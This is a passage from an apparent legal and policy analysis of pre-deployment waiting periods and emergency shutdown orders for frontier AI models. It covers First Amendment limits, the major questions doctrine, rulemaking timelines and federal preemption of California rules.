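The Supreme Court described such procedures in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case on film censorship. Any restraint before a court rules must be brief and of fixed length, the court must decide promptly, and the censor must go to court and prove its case. A 30-day wait that ends unless officials obtain a court order fits these conditions well, but an approval process without a deadline does not, however useful it might be for safety.

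Anthropic's bill would be the least exposed to a First Amendment challenge, since a judge has to act first. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can act alone but has to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asks for one. In California, a shutdown order would take effect at once, and the developer would have to seek an injunction, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. California's approach is faster in an emergency but more exposed to a First Amendment challenge.

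The government might avoid the *Freedman* conditions by arguing that its rule doesn't depend on what a model expresses. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court didn't require those conditions for content-neutral park permits. A waiting period triggered by a certain amount of compute looks neutral too. The argument is weaker if the trigger is a model's ability to explain how to make a weapon, although that trigger is much more closely related to the danger.

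Mark and Scher see a larger obstacle in administrative law. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance, so a president would find it very hard to impose a general waiting period by reinterpreting an old statute. The Institute for Law & AI also wants Congress to legislate rather than have the government rely on its existing powers.

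Even with a new statute, agencies may write rules too slowly. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for its main rules. At the median pace, the top model on Epoch AI's index would change three or four times in that period. Congress could save time by specifying the length of the wait and what triggers it in the statute. But a fixed trigger would soon be out of date, as the EU's compute threshold shows, so the agency would still need authority to adjust it.

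Mark and Scher worry less about due process, provided the law defines what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A waiting period can be a simple way to do this. The developer may launch on day 31 unless officials have extended the wait for stated reasons, and it can contest the extension.

A state waiting period would also face federal opposition. A Justice Department task force is already targeting California's AI laws, according to Moses. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act would have overridden, for three years, state rules on what developers do before deployment. Those rules would have included a compulsory wait. The narrower July bill would block new state obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting, so California might still be able to impose a plain 30-day wait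 but not one that depended on an audit. Trahan's November version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.
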